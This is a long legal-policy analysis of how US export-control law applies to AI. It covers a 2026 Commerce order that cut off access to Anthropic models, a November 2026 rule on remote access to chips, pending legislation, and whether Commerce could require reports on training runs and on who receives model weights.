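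The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion withdrew the complaint a week after filing it. Commerce can probably avoid a ruling the same way next time, by lifting an order before a judge reaches the merits. The June letters are therefore weak evidence of what ECRA allows, though they show what Commerce was willing to do under it.

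Congress has not settled the question either. In August 2026 a group of senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) of the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

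### How Americans lost access

Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users, though the order did not require Anthropic to cut them off. A US citizen in the United States was not a foreign person, and giving that citizen access was not an export on any reading of ECRA.

Sorting users would have been difficult even with more time. A location check can't distinguish a citizen in Ohio from a student next door on a visa. A passport check would wrongly exclude permanent residents and refugees, who are not foreign persons under the EAR. An American who works in Paris for a French company poses another problem, because the company is a foreign person but the employee is not. For business customers, Anthropic would have needed information about each employer and each user, much of which its customers held.

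In practice, an export order can therefore close a domestic service, and this could happen again to any developer that can't identify its users. That puts much more pressure on a developer than losing foreign sales alone. But the government gained no legal power over domestic transfers. If Anthropic had already verified its users' status, it could have kept serving Americans without asking Commerce, and the letter would have given Commerce no basis for demanding their names. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

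The order gave companies a reason to start recording users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls for checking it. In 2009 BIS had told a cloud provider that it did not need to ask users for it. A developer that now keeps these records can respond to the next order by blocking only foreign users, but it will also have a list of those users that BIS could request.

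The order also harmed allies. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary in charge of export controls, argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology. He also thinks that loose controls let dangerous technology leak and that no technical fix is permanent, so his argument does not favour leaving such models uncontrolled.

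### What Commerce got in return, and what it could ask for

Anthropic's commitments came closer to a reporting duty than anything in the diffusion rule. In the 30 June letter, Lutnick listed its commitments to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. Accounts of the first commitment differ slightly. Spencer Fane says Anthropic agreed to detect and "address" security risks, while Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says it agreed to detect and report them. Under Baran's version, Anthropic might have to tell the government about a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

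Anthropic described its promises in more detail. It would:

- give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test them before a broad release;
- notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- share its threat intelligence reports with the government before publishing them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

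None of these promises includes reporting a training run. The government would learn of a model through early access before the public did, but only after Anthropic had trained it. The promises also do not include a regular list of users. A report of malicious activity might identify an account or a group, but not the millions of ordinary customers.

The annex of 26 June came closest to being a list of recipients. Commerce approved organisations by name, so it had to know which ones would use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees as a class, so Commerce did not need the employees' names. On the same day, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to Mayer Brown. The developer said it did so at the government's request.

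A formal licence application would have produced more. Under section 744.22(d), an applicant must include all known information about the military-intelligence uses or users involved. For a Canadian bank there would usually be nothing to include, but Commerce can attach conditions to any licence it grants. For a hosted model, it could plausibly have required Anthropic to:

- name each foreign organisation with access, and its ultimate parent;
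- record the nationality of individual users and keep the records for inspection;
- report accounts that appeared to hide their location or owner;
- say where it stored copies of the weights and who could reach them.

Each of these has some connection to the risk that a foreign intelligence service might obtain the model. A condition requiring Anthropic to report the computing power used in its next training run would be harder to connect to that risk, because the licence would not cover the next model. Commerce might get the same information informally, since Anthropic had agreed to discuss protocols for future models.

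Breaking a licence condition violates ECRA and can lead to fines. But by the end of June Anthropic had no licence, because Commerce had withdrawn the requirement in return for a set of promises. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, quote Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Another shutdown would cost Anthropic far more than most fines. But if the first order was unlawful, so was the threat to repeat it, and a company willing to stay offline while it sued might not have to keep its promises.

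An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. At the House hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that developers who stay out of the scheme are now aware that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models.

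That threat works on developers with foreign customers or foreign staff, which include most of the leading American ones. It would have little effect on the Texas company described at the start of this report, which employs only Americans and keeps its model on its own servers. That company would lose nothing if ordered to stop giving the model to foreigners, so Commerce could not get a report on its training run by offering to lift the order.

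## The November 2026 rule on remote computing and the bills to widen the act

Five months after the Anthropic order, BIS addressed remote computing again, this time in a public rule about chips. Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Japan and use them over the internet. The interim final rule of 19 November 2026, which also removed the entry for model weights, requires a licence for much of that business. BIS said in its press release that it aimed to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres "in third countries".

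BIS put the licence requirement on the chips that provide rented computing power, rather than declaring the rental itself an export. That choice determines which services the rule covers and what the government can learn from it.

### Controlling the service through the chip

New section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control, which means that the need for a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the item. A party needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

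Suppose a dealer in California sells 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre operator in Osaka. The dealer needs a licence before shipping if it knows that the operator has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Shanghai company. Otherwise, it can ship without a licence under this section. If the operator then signs the Shanghai company three months later, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster point out that the requirement applies even if whoever holds the chips took no part in the original sale.

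ECRA supports this approach because it defines an in-country transfer as "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item within one foreign country, without mentioning movement of the item. An operator could still object that it bought the chips to rent them out and still does, so neither the use nor the user has changed. It could add that any change of user did not happen within Japan, because the new tenant is in Shanghai. BIS's best answer is that the chips' end use changes where the chips are, and that training a Chinese company's model is a different use from running a Japanese bank's software. That is a reasonable reading of the definition, though no court has tested it.

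The same question affects older contracts. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to transfer advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. If a new tenant has always counted as a new end user, some rentals from before the November 2026 rule may have needed a licence too. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legal status of those deployments "significant but contestable".

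The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn the 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing but "materially narrows" what they leave uncontrolled. Renting out remote access to chips too weak for the control list is still an unregulated service, even when the customer is in Beijing. The main exception is the general restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence work.

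BIS also barred companies from using the *de minimis* rule for foreign-made products that contain covered American chips. Under that rule, foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts usually fall outside the EAR. BIS treats a server assembled in Taiwan around covered American chips like the chips themselves.

### How many chips make a "significant" volume

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, an engineer multiplies the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

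1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore reaches the threshold when it gives these customers access to about 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. About 334 of them reach the threshold.

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that the diffusion rule used as its threshold for model weights. BIS evidently wanted to cover much more than the largest training runs. The rule mentions both training and running advanced models, and a company can serve many users with a few hundred chips.

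TPP measures speed, so it doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese company with 700 H100s could do nearly 9 × 10^24 operations in a year without its access exceeding 12,000,000 TPP. With 800, it would exceed that figure immediately, even if it used them for only an hour and did about 10^21 operations. An operator can easily check this kind of threshold because it can count chips without looking at what they are doing.

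Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company with 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo would exceed the threshold if the two sites worked that way. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

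It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to power provided to "companies". Four unrelated Chinese firms with 200 H100s each would exceed the limit together but not separately, and a cautious operator would count their computing power together.

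### Recommender systems and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social network users. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could cover a lot of computing, since large retail and social media companies run such systems constantly.

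The exception also gives an operator more reason than any other part of the rule to find out what its customers are computing. The same H100 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. An operator that relies on the exception for 5,000 chips needs some basis for believing that they are all used for permitted work, such as a contract term, a technical check or regular statements from the customer. For most other rentals, the operator needs to know only who the customer is and how many chips the customer can use.

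Operators that already served D:5 or Macau companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS applies the 90-day period to data centres that already provide the service, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance with its own conditions.

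The wording of that threat is odd, because breaching a licence requirement normally leads to fines or prosecution. BIS may have had a legal difficulty in mind. An operator that signed a Chinese tenant in 2025 and continues to serve it has not exported anything since the rule took effect, and arguably has not changed the chips' use, so there may be no new transaction to license. BIS can still make it hard for the operator to buy more chips, which is a serious penalty for a growing data centre.

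### The five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

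Some evidence supports the concern about diversion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in a chip industry newsletter, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. In the customs figures it compares, China reports receiving 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The category includes ordinary servers, so the gap alone does not prove smuggling. But servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which the article considers too high for anything but AI machines.

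Companies reacted before BIS had enforced anything. Nanos and colleagues cite a press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the new country licence for chips they receive in the five countries if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips files a report. As with the encryption reports, filing takes the place of a licence. The exclusion applies only to the country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still falls under section 744.24 if it gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power.

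### What companies must find out and report

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips designed by others) to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. This check is broader than the licence test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean firm with a 20% Chinese shareholder might not need a licence, but the data centre operator should know about the shareholder.

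The rule covers indirect access and computing done for a D:5 company, so a data centre operator has to consider resellers and contractors as well as the customer named on the contract. If it rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, it needs to ask who the reseller's customers are and keep that information current, because a change of tenant can create a new licence requirement.

BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless the foundry making them could show otherwise or the designer had an approved status. The November rule allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in some countries, so the foundry must establish where the designer and its ultimate parent are based.

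| Duty | Who bears it | What it can reveal | Who has the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Due diligence on customers | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries | Customers' headquarters, and owners in D:5 countries or Macau | The company |
| Licence application under section 744.24 | The exporter, or the data centre if the use changes later | A planned service for a D:5 or Macau company | BIS, before the service starts |
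| Report on chips for US-headquartered buyers in the five countries | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | Chips reaching an American company's site abroad | BIS |
| Records of controlled transactions | The parties to the transaction | Contracts, invoices and correspondence | The company, for five years, and BIS if it asks |

The record-keeping duty comes from part 762 of the EAR, which applies to export transactions generally. It matters more here than usual because so much depends on what an operator knew and when. An operator that has asked its customers the right questions and kept the answers can defend itself later. It does not routinely have to send those answers to the government unless it needs a licence.

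None of these duties requires the operator to report a training run. The licence application could come close, since an operator seeking approval for a Chinese customer will probably have to explain what the customer intends to do. BIS could also attach conditions to the licence, including later reports. But an application describes a plan, and the operator may not know the size of the model, the amount of data or whether the customer finished the training.

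Reports on American buyers would give officials more information about the capacity to train. Suppose a US company puts 20,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. If the seller reports that number, officials can calculate that the site could perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. They could not tell whether the company had trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or rented the chips to banks, and the seller might not know either.

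BIS requires closer checks on remote users when it licenses chips for China itself. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a buyer in China must use rigorous "know your customer" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. These conditions apply to particular chips and their buyers, so they do not give BIS a general register of computing customers.

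### A Chinese customer in Oregon

In the earlier example of a US cloud company with a Malaysian client, whether the company needs a licence now depends on where the chips are. The client, a subsidiary of a Chinese internet firm, wants to rent 2,000 advanced chips for 90 days. If they are H100s, their total processing performance is about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. The cloud company needs a licence to begin the service if the chips are in Malaysia, unless the job is a recommender system, but section 744.24 does not require one if they are in Oregon.

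The rule's licence requirement applies only to an export, reexport or in-country transfer. Under ECRA's definitions, an operator in Oregon does none of these when it moves chips in from a warehouse in Nevada, imports them from Taiwan or changes tenants. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", which in ordinary English includes Oregon, but the phrase describes the destination of the chips, not the transactions that need a licence.

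Other wording also suggests that the rule covers only data centres outside the United States. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the press release refers to third countries. Crowell & Moring describe the older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies as applying to "all destinations outside the United States". Chinese companies can therefore do more than rent data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that it is not illegal for them to build their own there and use them from abroad.

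"Wherever located" could still matter for an operator with linked sites in several countries. Suppose the cloud company serves one Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Osaka and 500 in Oregon, run as a single system. Neither site exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they reach about 15.8 million. BIS could argue that the Oregon chips count towards the total and that sending the other 500 to Osaka therefore requires a licence. The company could avoid the problem by serving the customer entirely from Oregon.

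The November rule restricts foreign data centres without placing equivalent restrictions on American ones, which gives the customer a reason to move its work to the United States. That is a strange result for a rule about Chinese access to computing power. BIS tried to avoid such a difference in an earlier policy. Its conditions for approved foreign data centres, reproduced by CustomsMobile, let them rent out chips for running AI models, and BIS would ban this only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources".

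There is a security argument for treating them differently. American officials can inspect a data centre in Oregon, obtain a court order for its records and, if necessary, cut off a customer. They also have less reason to fear that its chips will be diverted, although Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of diverted chips. But a customer can still train a powerful model in Oregon and download the weights, which are no longer on the control list.

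The US-person rules on weapons and military-intelligence work still apply in Oregon. Export law does not require the company to ask permission or file a report to serve an ordinary commercial customer. In January 2024, Commerce proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. It relied on IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, instead of ECRA.

### Two attempts to amend the act

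The ENFORCE Act of 2024 was the broader of the two bills. Representative Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it that May with members of both parties. It would have given Commerce express authority to control exports of AI systems that pose serious national security risks, for instance by helping people make weapons of mass destruction. It would also have let the department stop Americans from working with foreigners to develop such systems. The second power would have filled a gap in ECRA's list of US-person activities, which does not mention AI. The committee approved the bill by a large majority, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

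The Remote Access Security Act would make remote access a fourth category that Commerce can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. In outline, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed. The House passed the present bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

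The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Nanos and colleagues, writing on 4 December, list it as pending. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the Senate has not passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Its definition would treat chips in Osaka and Oregon alike, because it depends on whether the user and the chip are in different places, not on whether the chip is abroad. It would not regulate anyone immediately, since BIS would first have to decide which kinds of remote access need a licence.

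| Situation | Section 744.24 today | If the Remote Access Security Act became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese company in Shanghai rents 2,000 H100s in Osaka | Licence needed, except for recommender systems | BIS could regulate the access directly |
| The same company rents 2,000 H100s in Oregon | No licence needed | BIS could require a licence |
| The same company rents 500 H100s in Osaka and no others | No licence needed | BIS could require a licence |
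| A user in Shanghai sends questions to a model hosted in Oregon | Not covered | BIS could require a licence if it first put the model on the control list |
| A US company in Texas trains its own model with American staff | Not covered | Not covered |

The bill would not change the last row, because remote access must involve a foreign person. It also does not create a duty to report anything. But it would let BIS require a license for the Oregon rental and then exempt cloud companies that reported such customers, as BIS does for American buyers in the five countries.

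### Does the bill show that ECRA stops short of remote access?

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown, writing about the Anthropic order, both treated the pending bill as a sign that existing law had not covered remote access. The bill lists remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Courts usually assume that each term in a statute has some effect, and the new term would add very little if using a computer from abroad already counted as one of the other three. BIS had also told companies for years that it did not.

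But legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency arguably already has, so that nobody can challenge it. The House of 2026 also has no special authority on what Congress meant in 2018. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court warned that later legislative history is a hazardous guide to an earlier statute, especially when the later proposal did not become law.

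The ENFORCE Act shows that an unfinished bill can settle little about what ECRA already covers. Someone could have inferred from the bill in 2024 that Commerce had no authority over AI models. The bill failed, and in January 2025, eight months after its introduction, BIS put closed model weights on the control list under ECRA as it stood. No court ruled on whether ECRA allowed this.

The Remote Access Security Act therefore deserves some weight as evidence of how House members understood the law, but less than the text of ECRA and BIS's own letters. The text and the letters are enough to make a strong case that remote use, by itself, is not an export. The November rule does not weaken that case, because BIS could adopt it without withdrawing what it had said about services. If the Senate passes the bill and the President signs it, BIS will have a much firmer basis for future orders like the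 one it sent to Anthropic, but the government will find it harder to argue that the June order was lawful under the old text.

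## A reporting rule put to the test

The Remote Access Security Act would not require any reporting. BIS would have to impose any duty to report training runs or who receives a model's weights, and it would need the power to do so under ECRA as it stands. The short rule below is an invented example for testing that power, and BIS has not proposed it.

> **Imaginary rule, for illustration only**
>
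> **(a) Training report.** Anyone who trains an AI model in the United States with more than 10^26 operations must tell BIS within 30 days of passing that figure. The report must include the developer's name, the model's name and where the developer keeps the weights.
>
> **(b) Foreign-recipient report.** Anyone who gives a foreign person a copy of such a model's unpublished weights, in the United States or abroad, must tell BIS within 30 days who received them and when.
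>
> **(c) All-recipient report.** Anyone who gives a copy of those weights to anyone else, including an American person or company in the United States, must report the same details.

The threshold comes from the weights entry that BIS removed in November 2026. The rule does not require anyone to get permission.

### The powers to demand information

Section 4813(a) of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title lists sixteen things that Commerce must do to run the export control system. Section 4820 of the U.S. Code adds powers to enforce it. Eight of these provisions could help someone defending the imaginary rule:

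| Provision | What Commerce can do | Limit in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4813(a)(7) | Require measures for compliance | They must concern export controls made under the act |
| 4813(a)(8) | Require information from US and foreign persons | It must be "necessary to carry out this subchapter" |
| 4813(a)(9) | Require people to identify items | The items must be "subject to controls" |
| 4813(a)(11) | Monitor shipments "and other means of transfer" | None stated |
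| 4813(a)(16) | Take any other action | It must be necessary to carry out the act, and no other law may prohibit it |
| 4820(a)(2) | Require and inspect books, records and other information | It must be for enforcement, from a person "subject to the provisions" of the act |
| 4820(a)(3) | Issue subpoenas for testimony and documents | It must be for enforcement |
| 4820(a)(5) | Inspect, search and seize items | The items must be subject to controls |

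Paragraph (8) of section 4813(a) is the most useful, because it covers information in general and does not require BIS to suspect a violation. It applies to foreign companies as well as American ones. Its weakness is that every demand must be "necessary" for something done under the act.

The powers in section 4820 are better suited to an investigation than to a routine report. If BIS suspected that a laboratory had sent weights to a Russian intelligence unit, it could subpoena the laboratory's records. If the laboratory refused, Commerce would have to ask a federal district court for an order, and the court would hear the laboratory before deciding. Disobeying that order would be contempt. An individual who claims the privilege against self-incrimination must still answer but receives immunity.

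Paragraph (16), the residual clause, is probably narrower than it looks. Courts tend to read such clauses in light of the specific powers around them. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let health officials make regulations they judged necessary to stop disease from spreading. It held that the power probably did not support a national ban on evictions, since the statute's examples were measures like fumigation and pest extermination. The other fifteen paragraphs of section 4813(a) concern lists, licences, transfers and their enforcement, so a court would probably expect an "other action" to serve the same system.

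Congress also changed the wording of the enforcement power in 2018. The 1979 act, in the U.S. Code (2017), let officials "require such reports or the keeping of such records" as well as obtain information. The 2018 replacement, section 4820(a)(2), does not mention reports. A company could argue that this narrows the power, but the omission probably changes little, because other parts of section 4820 refer to "reporting requirements" and section 4819 sets penalties for ignoring them.

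Section 4820(i) requires BIS to keep the cost of reporting down as far as "effective enforcement and compilation of useful trade statistics" allow. Both purposes concern trade, which suggests that Congress had reports about exports in mind.

What BIS collected would mostly stay confidential, so outside researchers would not learn from the rule who was training large models. Section 4820(h) forbids BIS to release information collected under a reporting requirement unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can see the reports if its chairman or senior minority member asks.

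### Reports that exporters already file

The EAR collect most of their standalone reporting duties in part 743, BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*. The text of March 2026 includes these:

| What the filer reports | When | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful computers exported to certain countries | By the end of the following month | The user's name and address, and serial numbers |
| Exports of more than 100 thermal imaging cameras to certain friendly countries | Twice a year | The recipient's name and address, and the cameras' model and serial numbers |
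| Quantum technology or software released to some foreign employees | Once a year | The same personal details as in a licence application |
| Advanced chips that a factory has made for certain outside designers | Every quarter | The designer, the products, the quantity and a customer-vetting form |

The camera report is an important precedent because it does not depend on a licence or a named licence exception. It covers exports that are "not authorized by an individually validated license", which on its face includes exports that don't need a licence. Most of the encryption reports, by contrast, are conditions of a licence exception.

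The quantum report is the closest match for an AI laboratory. BIS lets companies and universities share certain quantum technology with their foreign employees under a general licence, which anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. If an employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in China, Russia or another country in Country Groups D:1 or D:5, the employer must report the release. It must also tell BIS within 30 days when that person leaves, and whether they are going to a job in one of those countries or to another employer in the United States. BIS therefore receives a report when such a physicist leaves a job in Boston for one in Chicago, even though the move is not an export, because the employer accepted that duty by using the general licence.

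None of the reports in part 743 covers production alone. Each filing of the chip report covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, even though the report's heading refers to factories "producing" advanced chips. The record-keeping rules in part 762 have the same limit, so they would help BIS check a report about recipients but would not support a report about a training run.

### Reporting foreign recipients

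Duty (b) is the easiest to defend. A company that sends its weights to Osaka has exported them. If weights are technology, as BIS classified them in 2025, the company also exports them when it copies them to a foreign engineer's laptop in Austin.

Removing the weights entry weakens this case less than it might seem to, because section 4801 of the U.S. Code defines a "controlled" item as any item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" under the act's main part. That is broader than the ordinary sense of an item on the control list. Unlisted weights can fit the definition, so sending them abroad can still be an export under the statute, even though it usually needs no licence.

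BIS would also have to explain why it needed the names. It could point to its restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence uses, which also cover unlisted items. Officials cannot check whether a military-intelligence unit has obtained a model if they do not know who holds it. They could also use the reports to decide whether to list weights again. A company might object that a report on a hospital in Toronto serves neither purpose. The objection would be stronger if the rule covered all software, but few companies hold models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they share the weights with few outsiders.

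Suppose a laboratory gives its weights to a Polish engineer in Austin in March and to a data centre operator in Osaka in April. The operator passes them to a firm in Kyoto in May. The laboratory would file the first two reports. The operator would have to file the third, because the move to Kyoto is an in-country transfer and section 4813(a)(8) lets BIS demand information from foreign persons. Making the operator comply would be harder because BIS has no office in Osaka from which to enforce a fine, though it could threaten the operator's supply of American chips.

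The reporting duty has two weak points. If a court held that weights were object code, the report would no longer cover the Polish engineer, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The report also could not cover people who only send questions to the model, because they do not receive the weights. To include them, BIS would have to revive the disputed theory behind the June 2026 order.

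### Reporting American recipients

The act also covers part of duty (c). If a laboratory sends weights to its own office in Toronto, or to a US company's data centre in Brazil, the recipient is American but the weights have left the country. BIS could require a report on that export. The imaginary foreign-recipient report is too narrow in this respect, because it misses exports to American recipients abroad.

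The rest of duty (c) has a much weaker basis. When an Austin company gives its weights to a Dallas company whose staff are all American, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. The handover is not an in-country transfer either, because the act limits that term to transfers within a foreign country, and BIS could not remove the limit by regulation.

BIS would have to argue that it needs domestic reports to police later exports. If a copy of the weights turned up in Shanghai, investigators could start from a list of every American holder. Paragraph (11) lets Commerce monitor "other means of transfer", and the Austin company's hand-off is a transfer in the everyday sense.

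This argument is too broad. Almost everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, and anything one American sells to another might later be exported. If that possibility were enough, BIS could demand a report on every domestic sale of a laptop or machine tool. A court would more likely read "transfer" in paragraph (11) alongside "shipments" and the rest of the act, which gives Commerce power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

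A narrower reporting duty might survive. Suppose the Dallas company has a Chinese parent. It is still a US person, so giving it the weights is not an export, but there is an obvious risk that it will send them to Shanghai. BIS could require a report when an American recipient has a parent in a D:5 country or has said that it plans to send the weights abroad. That report would concern a likely export rather than domestic trade in general. The rule would still be open to challenge, but BIS could explain why it needed each name.

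### Reporting training runs

BIS would defend duty (a) by pointing to the decisions that ECRA requires it to make. It must keep and regularly update a list of controlled items. Under section 4813(a)(6), it must have a way to assess whether foreign products are so similar to American ones that a control would be pointless. Under section 4811, it must also continually evaluate how its controls affect American technological leadership. BIS cannot do any of this properly for a model whose existence the developer has kept secret.

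The argument is stronger because weights can leave the country quickly. BIS can control an item overnight, but only if it knows about it. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the 800 gigabytes of weights in Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, abroad in under 11 minutes. A report that arrives after the first export may therefore come too late.

Case law also gives some support to requiring reports without first suspecting a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require companies to report on how they were complying with an order. The Court said an agency may investigate simply because it "wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant to its inquiry. Cremean (2025) writes in *AI Export Controls* that policymakers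 deliberately drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively, with emerging technologies particularly in mind.

The reply is that a power to gather information for export control does not extend to domestic production. The Texas company has not exported anything, offered to do so or helped with a listed weapon. In *Morton Salt*, the companies were already under an order, and the reports showed whether they were obeying it. The Texas company has no comparable obligation for BIS to check, since exporting model weights does not in itself currently require a licence.

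The statute's treatment of new technology supports the same conclusion. Section 4817 sets up a process for finding technologies that the control list misses, which is the same problem BIS would be trying to solve. Congress listed sources for that process, such as classified information and expert advice, but did not list compulsory reports from developers. The word "including" leaves the list open, so the omission is not conclusive. But where Congress wanted companies to supply information about a product they had not exported, it attached the duty to an application. Section 4815, for example, requires a licence applicant to explain how the proposed export would affect the defence industrial base.

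The argument that BIS needs reports to decide what to control also has no natural limit. It would apply equally to every new jet engine, battery and drug. Large AI models may be more dangerous than most of these, and they are easier to send abroad. Those are good reasons for Congress to create a reporting duty, but weaker evidence that it created one in 2018 with the phrase "necessary to carry out this subchapter".

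The case against a permanent duty to report every large training run is stronger. BIS would do better with a more modest rule. It could put weights back on the control list, then rely on paragraph (9) to require developers to identify finished models that meet the entry. That paragraph concerns items "subject to controls", and a finished set of listed weights is such an item even while it is stored on a server in Texas. This argument isn't safe either, because paragraph (9) may mean only that exporters must label what they ship, but it is closer to the text than the argument for requiring reports on training.

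A single survey would also be easier to justify than open-ended reporting, because it would inform a specific decision under the act and end once BIS made that decision. For example, if BIS were deciding whether to restore the weights entry at 10^26 operations or a higher figure, it could ask developers how many of their models each threshold would cover.

Many laboratories employ foreign staff, which could change the answer. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If a French engineer on the training team downloads a checkpoint, the laboratory has probably made a deemed export before the run ends. BIS could then demand information about that run as part of the circumstances of an export. It could not use this argument against the Texas company, whose team is entirely American.

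### Why the 2024 proposal used another statute

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a duty very like the imaginary training report. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, would have made US companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have asked follow-up questions, including who owned and possessed the weights. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government make sure that American industry can meet the country's defence needs. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told Commerce to use that act. The act suited the task because it lets the President require reports "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it, and it expressly covers studies of what American industry can do. BIS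 argued that makers of weapons, satellites and security software would need advanced models, so the government had to know which companies were building them and how reliable the models were. The reporting duty would not have depended on an export, and BIS placed the rule in part 702 of its regulations, outside the EAR.

The choice does not prove that ECRA lacks the same power. The President had picked the statute, so BIS did not need to consider whether another would do, and an agency with a clear power has little reason to test a doubtful one. The proposal does show the language Congress uses when it wants the government to study domestic industry, and ECRA has no equivalent passage.

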